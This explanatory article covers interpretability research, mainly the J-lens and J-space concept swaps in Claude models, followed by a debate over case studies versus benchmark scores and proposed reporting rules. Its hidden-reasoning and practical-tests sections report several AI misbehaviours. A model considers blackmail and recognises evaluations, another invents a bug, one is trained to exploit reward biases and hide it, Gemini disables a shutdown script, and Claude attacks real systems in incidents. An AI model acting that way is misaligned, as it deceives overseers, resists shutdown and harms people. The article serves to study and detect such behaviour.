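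The lens may not work in small models. In *J-Lens*, a failed replication on GPT-2, it ranked the right answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and using 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. That result alone isn't strong evidence against the lens, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst of the three at predicting Sonnet's next word, which isn't its purpose. But in GPT-2 it also lost on a task that, according to *J-Lens*, it should have won.

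### The J-space and the swap

The J-lens gives every token its own vector at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so almost any activation is a weighted sum of enough J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of only a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. Any activation splits into the nearest point in the J-space, called its J-space component, and a remainder.

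The limit is 25 because, beyond about that many J-lens vectors, adding another typically improved the reconstruction of an activation less than adding a random direction did. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the model represents lies outside it.

J-lens vectors for different words usually overlap, so a swap has to separate their amounts first. Let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ contain the vectors for "spider" and "ant". Its pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ finds the amounts $c$ of the two vectors that best reproduce the activation, and $\sigma$ exchanges those amounts:

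$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Suppose $v_s = (1, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation is $(5, 0)$. The activation contains 5 of "spider" and 0 of "ant", so the swap produces $5v_t = (3, 4)$. The simpler formula for directions at right angles would incorrectly give 3 of "ant" because the two directions overlap. The swap would then produce $(4.2, 1.6)$, which still contains more "spider" than "ant".

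### Where the concepts appear

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, J-lens readings were mostly noise. From about layer 38, the top words began to make sense and often stayed the same over several neighbouring tokens. After about layer 92, the lens mostly showed the next word of the output. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, at the relevant words of the question.

These boundaries come from the lens, so the early layers might contain concepts that it can't detect. An experiment that measured activations without the lens gives some support for the lower boundary. The researchers blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's activation until the blend passed a threshold,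 then jumped to the other's.

The experiment resembles one that the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache requested after seeing an early draft. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they asked whether concepts enter the J-space abruptly, as their theory of consciousness predicts for the brain. The study borrows the term "global workspace" from that theory but takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

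Arithmetic allows a more precise check on location. Claude Opus 4.5 answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking at about layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. Patching, which doesn't use the lens, located the three steps at about the same layers. The researchers averaged activations over many sums in which the first result was some other number, subtracted the average for sums in which it was 21, and added the difference at one layer at a time. This changed the answer only around layer 71. The equivalent patch for 42 worked around layer 79, and the one for 49 only in the last few layers.

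### Changing the unspoken step

The spider-to-ant swap was one of many. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 50 factual questions with a known unspoken step, and replaced the concept in each step with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's first choice. Swaps succeeded on 54% of questions in Haiku 4.5, and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 questions, each rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the difference between Haiku and the larger models could be partly due to chance.

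The method also worked on plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" before the second line began. Swapping it with "light" made the line end in "morning light" instead. The change from "coming" to "morning" agrees with the 2025 finding that a planned rhyme affects the words before it.

In another example, the model saw a series of choices between A and B, ending in A. The prompt said the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and asked it to decide whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. At the final full stop, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these signals reversed the answer in both versions. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic had invited to review the study, finds this especially convincing in *A Review of Anthropic's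 Global Workspace Paper*. Nanda sees no good reason for a full stop to carry this decision if the model is only predicting the next word.

### Does the swap smuggle in the answer?

The J-lens vector for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then also replace some "8" with "6", so the result would not show whether the model had identified the animal.

To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly, at different depths. If the animal swap worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the unspoken step took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

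Nanda considers a subtler version of the same rival explanation. For a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and arrive at Paris without identifying France. Swapping France and swapping Paris should then be about equally effective. Nanda thinks the depth results make both versions unlikely in Claude. But in Nanda's replication on another model, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. Researchers therefore need to rerun the control for each model, and preferably for each type of question.

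Arithmetic is a stricter test because the same replacement should give different answers at different steps. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 in the sum above made 70 the top answer, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 gave 133, or 63 × 2 + 7. A swap that pushed a fixed answer into the output couldn't produce both results. Replacing the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

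### Inside and outside the J-space

The model might also hold a second copy of the concept outside the J-space, and use that copy to work out the answer. The researchers tested this with a direction for each unspoken step that they made without the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each direction into its J-space component, which typically held 10–15% of the variance, and the rest. Then they repeated the swaps on 90 questions:

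| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space component of the new direction | 61% |
| The rest of the new direction | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space amounts held at their normal values | 6% |

Clamping the J-space amounts, or holding them fixed, prevents later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-space. This reduced success from 28% to 6%, so most of what looked like a substantial second route seems to lead back through the J-space.

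In a similar experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They tried to replace the chosen item by swapping different parts of its representation. They scaled every change to the same size, so a large disturbance in any direction would not explain a difference in results. Swapping J-lens vectors brought the new item into the model's top five outputs 88% of the time, compared with 59% for J-space components and only 5% for the remainders.

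This second result is less surprising because the J-lens picks out directions by their tendency to make the model say a word, so its vectors should be good at making the model say "rugby". The two-step questions are better evidence, since how the lens is built doesn't guarantee that a vector for saying "ant" will make the model answer "6".

Random directions were also the baseline for measuring how strongly later parts of the model respond to J-lens vectors. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about 10 times as much as random directions. It amplified individual neurons' output directions no more than random ones.

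The researchers then looked for attention heads that carry J-space content between positions, and switched off the top 1% of heads in the middle layers. To test the effect, they added a concept to the activations on the user's message and asked the model to identify an implanted thought. The model named the concept 54% of the time with the heads on and 9% with them off. Switching off any of five random sets of heads from the same layers caused no similar drop. With only five random sets, a permutation p-value can't fall below 1/6, but the gap is large.

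### What should stay the same

If a swap disrupts the model in general, it should also affect tasks that don't depend on the swapped signal. In the Spanish-to-French experiment, which used eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that depended on the language, but the model kept writing in Spanish. It also detected when the researchers inserted a French sentence.

*J-Space*, an explanatory article that reproduces a small example on an open model, describes this as two routes for using the same fact. But the researchers made the swap only at the words of the question. They left the passage unchanged, so the model could still get the language from it when writing the continuation.

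An experiment on line lengths avoids that problem by making the swap at every position. The researchers showed the model text with regular line breaks and replaced the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 65 instead of 46. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered S instead of F. When it continued the text, it still broke the line in the usual place. However, the lens showed almost no numbers during the continuation, so there was little to swap. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can keep track of line length without these vectors, but a poor test of whether the swap causes general damage.

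A broader test removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, over a range of layers. To avoid simply blocking the answer, the researchers kept the vectors for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Over the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text barely declined. Performance on maths problems declined less when the model wrote out its reasoning, which would make sense if written steps replace some of the internal ones. The removal also made the model's descriptions of experiences, including those of fictional people, more mechanical. Other disturbances of the same size at the same layers and positions left those descriptions close to normal.

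Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test from psychology in which a person has to avoid an obvious response. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the later middle layers made the model less likely to say it under either instruction. Removing it from the earlier middle layers had almost no effect when the model was asked for the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Removing a different country, with a change of equal size, increased those errors much less. The early signal therefore seems to help the model avoid the word, which a general tendency to say "France" wouldn't explain.

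Dehaene and Naccache also describe preliminary results from a test in which the first word of a sequence determines the last (for example, "violin" determines "river"). Removing J-space content impaired prediction of the last word when other words came between it and the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

### Where the swaps failed

The weakest results came from a test of whether one swap works for many questions. If the vector for France is a general signal, replacing it with the vector for China should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The researchers tried 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps for each type. Only 76 of the 192 swaps made the predicted answer the model's first choice. Doubling the size of the change raised this to 101, but also moved the activation further than an exact swap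 would.

Success rates differed widely between categories. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between numbers in none of 48. Months and animals together had 34 successes in 96 trials, and most of those successes were for months. After a failed swap, the model usually still gave the original answer.

Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that swaps of numbers failed because the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in directions that the J-lens vectors don't match well. The swaps of 21 and 42 succeeded, however, so the method works for some numbers.

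The lens also has no vector for a concept that takes several tokens to write, such as Tchaikovsky. The researchers made vectors for some of these concepts by averaging activations just before the model would write the word, then correcting for patterns common to all words. When they replaced Tchaikovsky's vector with Beethoven's, the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. Swapping the names' first tokens could not produce this change. However, the averaged vectors sometimes pick up the final answer instead of the intermediate concept, as the tuned lens does.

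### Looking for hidden reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to look for reasoning the model didn't write down. When Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail" before the model replied. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

The researchers removed the vectors for 28 words and word fragments connected with tests and fiction. The model then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

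Nanda trusts experiments like this less because the model writes freely over many tokens. Removing the vector for "fake" may only make the model less likely to write the word. Without that word in its written reasoning, everything that follows may change, even if the intervention never touched an internal suspicion. With the spider question, the researchers look only at the next word, so a change in earlier wording can't affect the result.

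Some evidence goes against the simpler explanation. In the unaltered runs, about 29% of responses (roughly 52) didn't mention a test, and none of those contained blackmail. If leaving out the remark were enough to produce the 7% rate seen after the intervention, the chance of no blackmail in 52 independent responses would be about 2%. Nanda also thinks there is probably some real effect. But the responses came from only six prompts, and those without the remark may differ in other ways. Blocking the same words from the output while leaving the activations alone would be a more direct test.

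Other cases better illustrate how the lens can suggest an explanation. Opus 4.5 once ignored search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and reported made-up news instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the search results, which suggested that the model had taken them for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it. Nanda was impressed because this explanation wasn't obvious from the transcript. In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before its text mentioned any deception.

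The researchers also tested a model that others had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this from users. On ordinary prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", the lens showed "reward" and "bias" as the model began to reply. Neither word appeared when the lens was applied to a comparison model without that training, and the logit lens did not show them in the trained model. Nanda considers this impressive too, but warns that such narrow training may make a model represent its training subject everywhere, so naturally occurring problems could be harder to detect.

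Automated auditing gave more mixed results. An AI agent used J-lens readings to assess 18 claims about six transcripts. On four transcripts it did about as well as an agent using natural language autoencoders (NLAs), and on two it did worse. In one of those two, Claude answered an English message in Russian. The NLA descriptions had indicated Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, but the J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian at that point. The scoring counted this against the J-lens because the accepted answers came from the NLA study, but without independent evidence, the NLA descriptions could equally be wrong.

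The researchers also trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them, then tested it without interruptions. On a test of whether it admitted to fabricating a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the lens. Removing 176 related vectors raised the score to 0.22. Removing the same vectors from the original model left its score at 0.25, so the removal didn't make models more dishonest in general. On a second test, of deceptive role-play, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but the corresponding removal raised it only to 0.23 and also raised the original model's score. Nanda thinks the experiment gives little support to the study's main claims, because many theories of how models work could have led to the same training.

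### A replication and a better lens

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens computed from only 25 passages. On ambiguous text, such as a crossword clue or the first line of an unidentified poem, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean", which the original study hadn't reported. Steering against these tokens made the model worse at recognising the kind of text. Nanda regards this as preliminary, because steering can also simply break the model.

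Nanda accepts that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, and that the J-lens gives useful but approximate access to it. The lens will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. Nanda expects these errors to matter more for interventions than for readings, because removing an inaccurate vector leaves part of the concept in place, and steering with one adds the error along with the concept. Nanda would use the lens early in an investigation to suggest explanations, then verify them with other methods.

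Later versions aim to reduce the errors. *R-Lens* changes the backward pass that computes the Jacobians, which makes readings in early layers clearer and reveals some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, which includes this change and also addresses a problem with the averaging. The original lens gives every position equal weight, although some positions have very noisy slopes. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian $J_{\ell,g}$ for each group $g$, and combines them with learned weights:

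$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_g w_g\, J_{\ell,g}$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. A final filter removes words that appear in readings for no good reason. In Anthropic's preliminary tests, the J++ lens found unspoken steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. More accurate vectors could also help explain the 48 failed number swaps. If the swaps failed because the original vectors were inaccurate, better vectors should make some of them work, but if the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, the swaps should still fail.

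## Case studies, aggregate scores and proposed reporting rules

Anthropic's researchers tried J-lens swaps on many types of question. The swaps worked about 40% of the time overall, but usually for countries and never for numbers. Readers who saw only the country swaps would have expected too much of the method, while the average alone might have led them to conclude that it is unreliable everywhere. Researchers disagree about which mistake does more harm, and so about whether to judge interpretability by worked examples or by scores.

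### The trouble with chosen examples

Researchers often choose which example to publish after they have seen the results. Anthropic's attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts a similar problem in brain imaging, where some studies reported spuriously large correlations between brain and behaviour because their analyses weren't independent. For example, researchers might use the same data to pick a brain region and to measure its effect. Different research groups also got different results from the same dataset and question. An interpretability case study involves at least as many choices as a brain imaging analysis, including the prompt, the layers, the intervention strength and how features are grouped.

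Chosen examples also don't show how often a method fails. All five replacements for "Texas" produced the right capital in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even if the researchers had picked those five places at random, five successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%. If they had tried an unknown number of others and published the best five, the success rate could not be estimated from the published results.

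Finally, a case study may not compare its method with a simpler one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigation at Google DeepMind where a simple method was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that it would shut down before finishing them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning rather than searching for a self-preservation feature. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

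Defenders of case studies reply that many claims don't depend on how often an effect occurs. One well-controlled poem is enough to show that a language model sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line. A case study can also cover more than one prompt. Anthropic's November 2025 notes describe 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku always answered correctly. Adding a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer lowered its accuracy to 48.1%.

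The researchers traced this to attention. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature, and together they reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Steering against the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. The harmful statement caused 67 errors, and 9 remained after the intervention. These results provide a proposed mechanism and some indication of how much of the behaviour it controls.

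### The trouble with scores

An average score can be good even when the proposed mechanism is wrong. The 13-head version of the name circuit in GPT-2 small had a better average score than the full circuit, and no one could have told from that average that heads were missing.

People can also improve a score without making progress on what they wanted it to measure. DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team tracked how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and found designs that did better. But Nanda and colleagues now think they made serious tactical errors, because nobody knew what a smaller reconstruction error implied about what an SAE could do. They also warn that optimising a practical test too hard can defeat its purpose. Their example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should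 lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

Defenders of aggregate scores usually reply that such faults belong to particular metrics. Without some common measure, researchers can't tell whether a new method is better than an old one, and Nanda and colleagues doubt they could have confidently given up on SAEs without practical tests. A score can also measure understanding fairly directly. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked others to find it, which is hard to do well without learning something true about the model. However, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so a high score still needs support from cases where nobody planted the goal.

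### What the benchmarks found

The broadest comparison of methods is MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues presented at ICML 2025. It has two tracks and four tasks: the name task studied in GPT-2 small, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and the ARC science questions. The five models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small model trained to contain a known circuit.

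In the first track, each method ranks the parts of a model by importance. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked share $k$, ablates the rest and calculates the circuit's faithfulness $f(k)$, where 1 means that it performs as well as the full model. It does this for circuits of many sizes and calculates two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR rises as the circuit performs better, while CMD rises as the circuit's performance departs from the model's in either direction. Suppose a circuit's faithfulness is 0.5 at half of the sizes and 1.5 at the other half. CPR is then 1, the same as for a circuit that matches the model at every size, but CMD is 0.5. Reporting both scores reveals some of the cancellation that a single average would hide.

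Attribution methods did best, along with methods that use gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. The strongest attribution methods average gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs instead of using just one, which reduces the error from assuming a constant slope. But a method with a good average score can still give some bad estimates. Plain attribution patching badly underestimated one head's effect in the name task, so a researcher who cares about a particular head still has to patch it.

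The second track tests how well a method can find a variable from a proposed algorithm, such as the position of the repeated name. Researchers exchange the features the method selects and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, while SAE features did no better than the raw neurons.

This ranking partly reflects the design of the test. DAS trains its directions to produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts, which is also what the benchmark measures on new inputs, whereas SAE training never uses the algorithm. A high score on new inputs also doesn't rule out the subspace illusion. So the track is good evidence about which method finds directions that control a variable, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses those directions.

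AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using sets of 500 concepts. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

| Method | Average steering score (0–2) |
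|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

Golden Gate Claude, the best-known case of steering, used an SAE feature and appeared very successful. Under AxBench's rules, however, a fluent reply that dwelt on the bridge and ignored the question would score zero. Golden Gate Claude showed that one direction has a specific effect on what the model writes, while AxBench measured whether such directions are a useful way to control a model. Prompting can outperform steering on AxBench without revealing what happens inside the model.

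SAEs scored low on AxBench partly because the researchers chose features by their written descriptions. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) discarded features that had little effect on the output. This improved steering two- to threefold and made SAEs competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. The two similar-looking "green" features in Claude illustrate the same problem. The AxBench result is therefore stronger evidence against choosing SAE features by their labels than against the features' directions.

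Google DeepMind's tests on detecting harmful requests are harder to dismiss. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) expected a classifier built from a few readable SAE features to rely less on accidental details of its training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts such as jailbreaks. However, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts, and the SAE-based classifiers did worse. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. SAEs also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from a model, known as unlearning.

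Nanda and colleagues still credit SAEs with discoveries that nobody had specified in advance, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows about a person. This fits both the scores and the cases. Researchers who already know what they are looking for can collect labelled examples and train a probe, which can use everything in the activation. An SAE discards some of that information, but it can suggest what to look for. The team decided that this benefit was too narrow to justify the effort the field was putting into SAEs.

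### The turn to practical tests

By December 2025, the DeepMind team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and was working on problems it considered directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. The team picks an important goal, finds a task on which researchers can measure progress today, and tries the easiest techniques first, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and probes. It still welcomes exploratory work but suggests checking after about two weeks whether that work has produced results.

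In the motivating example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this simple vector. The result was useful even without identifying a circuit, because it gave auditors a reason not to trust the 0%. Showing that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests would require more evidence, including evidence that unrelated changes of the same size don't raise the rate in the same way.

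Some readers objected that important science rarely starts from a plan for its effects. One commenter pointed out that Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world before inventing it. Nanda and colleagues accept that some people should do undirected research and say their own team disagrees about how much. They argue only that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. They also quote Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic produced the Sonnet result. Lindsey instead prefers to explore freely, then check what he finds with an objective task.

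*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the pragmatic approach judges interpretability methods, which take extra work, against methods that never look inside the model. The essay predicts that the interpretability work that survives will be whatever outperforms those methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand more. It cites natural language autoencoders as an example of a failing method, since their descriptions can be false and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced them.

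The pressure is real, but that example is too harsh. When Claude unexpectedly replied in Russian, the unreliable descriptions were still useful because the researchers treated them as leads and had another way to check them.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that models are writing down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that only reads text will miss more.

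AI systems have been involved in incidents that include cyberattacks on real people and systems. Lindsey notes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. In one set of incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. Better isolation might prevent a repeat if Claude believed it was in a simulation, but if it realised the targets were real and carried on, the problem lies in the model.

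Investigating an incident like this requires stronger evidence than most research does, because the question is about one event, and a method that is right 80% of the time could be wrong about it. Being able to read a "simulation" signal in the model wouldn't be enough either, because the model might have represented the idea without acting on it. Investigators would have to change that signal at the point where the model made its decision and show that comparable changes to other signals don't have the same effect. Even then, they would learn only what the model does in a rerun, which may differ from what it did in the incident.

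The investigators also know the outcome, which makes it easy to find features that fit it. In addition, a company has an interest in how an investigation of its own product turns out. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate these incidents. METR gets access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks.

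### Naming the assumptions

Researchers made several proposals for stricter reporting in 2026. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) borrows its proposal from economics. People who take a job-training course may earn more afterwards, but this shows that the course raised their wages only if certain conditions hold, for instance that they wouldn't have earned more anyway. Economists call such conditions identification assumptions, and readers expect authors to state them. The wage difference can be large and precisely measured even when an assumption is false.

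Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers tend to report the equivalent of the wage difference, such as a faithfulness score or the effect of an ablation, as if it identified the mechanism. For activation patching, they list three assumptions that authors usually leave out:

- The circuit includes every causal path that matters.
- The patch doesn't activate a path that is normally dormant.
- The metric reflects the property that the researchers care about.

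The subspace illusion is a failure of the second assumption. One assumption about SAEs is that their features are the model's own units and don't depend on how researchers trained the SAE. Leask and colleagues tested this in 2025 by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. About a third of the larger SAE's features were missing from the smaller one. Many of the larger SAE's features also broke down into combinations of other features.

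Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. They also want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. These rules don't commit authors to a particular theory of causation.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to see how far current practice is from this. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as causal support, and three more did so with caveats. The remaining two, which distinguished validation scores from causal support, were both critiques of existing methods.

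The audit has serious limits, most of which Lin and Liu acknowledge. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the problem is, and one person did all the coding. Some of the codes are also debatable. The audit records no test that could have falsified the claim in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the study of the name circuit. But that study's completeness test examined the first of Lin and Liu's assumptions without calling it an assumption, and the study reported the large discrepancies it found. A paper with no section on its assumptions may therefore still have tested them.

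An extension to 30 papers used two coders, who saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section, but nobody can establish that from an abstract. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. If $P_o$ is the share of papers on which they agreed and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, the standard measure of agreement is

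$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The coders agreed on 57% of the papers. Chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement, so $\kappa$ was only 0.26. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that the papers are unclear, though an unclear coding rule would have the same effect. Their argument doesn't depend on the counts, because a causal conclusion rests on its assumptions regardless of how many papers state them.

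### Confidence bounds for a stated claim

Listing assumptions doesn't tell a reader how precise a score is. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a statistical method for this. Researchers first specify the inputs $X$ and interventions $I$ that the claim covers, and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. They then estimate the average over that whole population:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

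A score such as "90% fidelity" means little unless the researchers say which interventions they used. For example, a test might exchange each variable in a proposed algorithm with a probability of 10% or 50%, and the 50% test is much more severe.

If they fix the number of tests $n$ in advance, the true average lies within $\varepsilon$ of the measured one with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when

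$$n \geq \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this requires 738 tests. But researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good. The guarantee then fails, because the score has many chances to look good by luck. Asiaee therefore divides the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points. The simplest version gives a margin of about 0.11 after 738 tests, instead of 0.05, but stays valid whenever the researchers stop. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary made certification 10 to 30 times more efficient in Asiaee's experiments.

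Researchers also like to concentrate on cases where an explanation seems to be failing. This finds problems faster but makes the average too pessimistic. The method corrects this by giving oversampled interventions less weight. Suppose an intervention makes up 1% of the population the claim covers but 11% of the sample. Each of its results then counts for 1/11 as much as it otherwise would.

Asiaee applied the method to small image networks and to the name circuit in GPT-2 small. He confirmed some claims of high fidelity but found no statistical support for some apparent differences between methods.

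The bounds work only for scores with a fixed range, so Asiaee sets patching scores below 0% to 0% and those above 100% to 100%. This changes the average being estimated, so if a patch recovers 50% on one prompt and 200% on another, the average falls from 125% to 75%. Miller and colleagues found many scores above 100% for the name circuit, so the two averages could differ a lot there. Researchers also can't tell from a confidence bound why an effect occurs. With enough tests, they could measure the effect of a misleading subspace very precisely.

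### A control for the variable itself

Eftekharizadeh addresses that gap by asking for a control specific to the variable in each claim. The control should go through the same procedure as the real intervention and match it as closely as possible, but carry no information about the variable. If $\Delta$ is the measured effect, $I_C$ the real intervention and $I_0$ the control, the evidence is the difference:

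$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Different kinds of evidence need different controls:

| Evidence | What else could explain it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They matter for almost everything | Equally important components from the same layers |
| A copied activation changes the output | Any foreign activation would | An activation carrying a different value of the variable, and a neutral one |
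| A direction predicts the variable, and changing it has an effect | The model doesn't use the variable there | A direction fitted to scrambled labels |

Eftekharizadeh gave four models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three of them, the hint raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet when asked to explain their answers, three of the four mentioned the hint at most 1.8% of the time. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the hint.

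In the most promising case, a direction in the activations predicted the hint with $R^2 = 0.95$, and changing the activations along this direction had a larger effect than changing them along a matched random one. Many papers would have reported only these results, but Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the labels, so that each example had the wrong hint attached, and fitted a new direction in the same way. The new direction produced 61–76% of the original effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on having identified the hint.

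The control may be too strict, because the activations used to fit the scrambled direction still contain information about the real hints, and the direction could pick some of it up by chance. Eftekharizadeh's rules allow for this sort of error. A claim must pass its control to succeed, but failing means only that the claim is "not established", because the model might use the hint in some way that the test didn't detect.

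Passing the control test isn't always enough either. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed the activations by different amounts. This can happen even when the two directions have the same length, because the size of an edit also depends on how much of each direction was already there. The comparison also changed which option the hint named and, at the same time, whether the hint agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass and both problems.

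The remaining rules limit researchers' freedom to search for an effect. Under these rules, researchers must choose the layer before seeing any effects of the intervention, analyse the final test data only once, and not keep increasing the intervention's strength until an effect appears.

### A reporting checklist

None of these proposals covers every failure that researchers have documented. A practical checklist would combine them with some older precautions:

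| What to report | A failure that shows why |
|---|---|
| How many cases the researchers tried and how many worked, by category | A 40% success rate for J-lens swaps hid 0 successes out of 48 for numbers |
| The result of the simplest method that might do the same job | Prompting beat SAE steering in AxBench |
| A check that the intervention changed the intended part | Huang found code that removed a slice of a whole layer's output instead of one head |
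| A final test on new data, planned in advance | Huang's evidence that five heads were specific to copying shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 |
| Results with other reasonable metrics and ablations | The name circuit scored 87% with one method and well over 100% with another |
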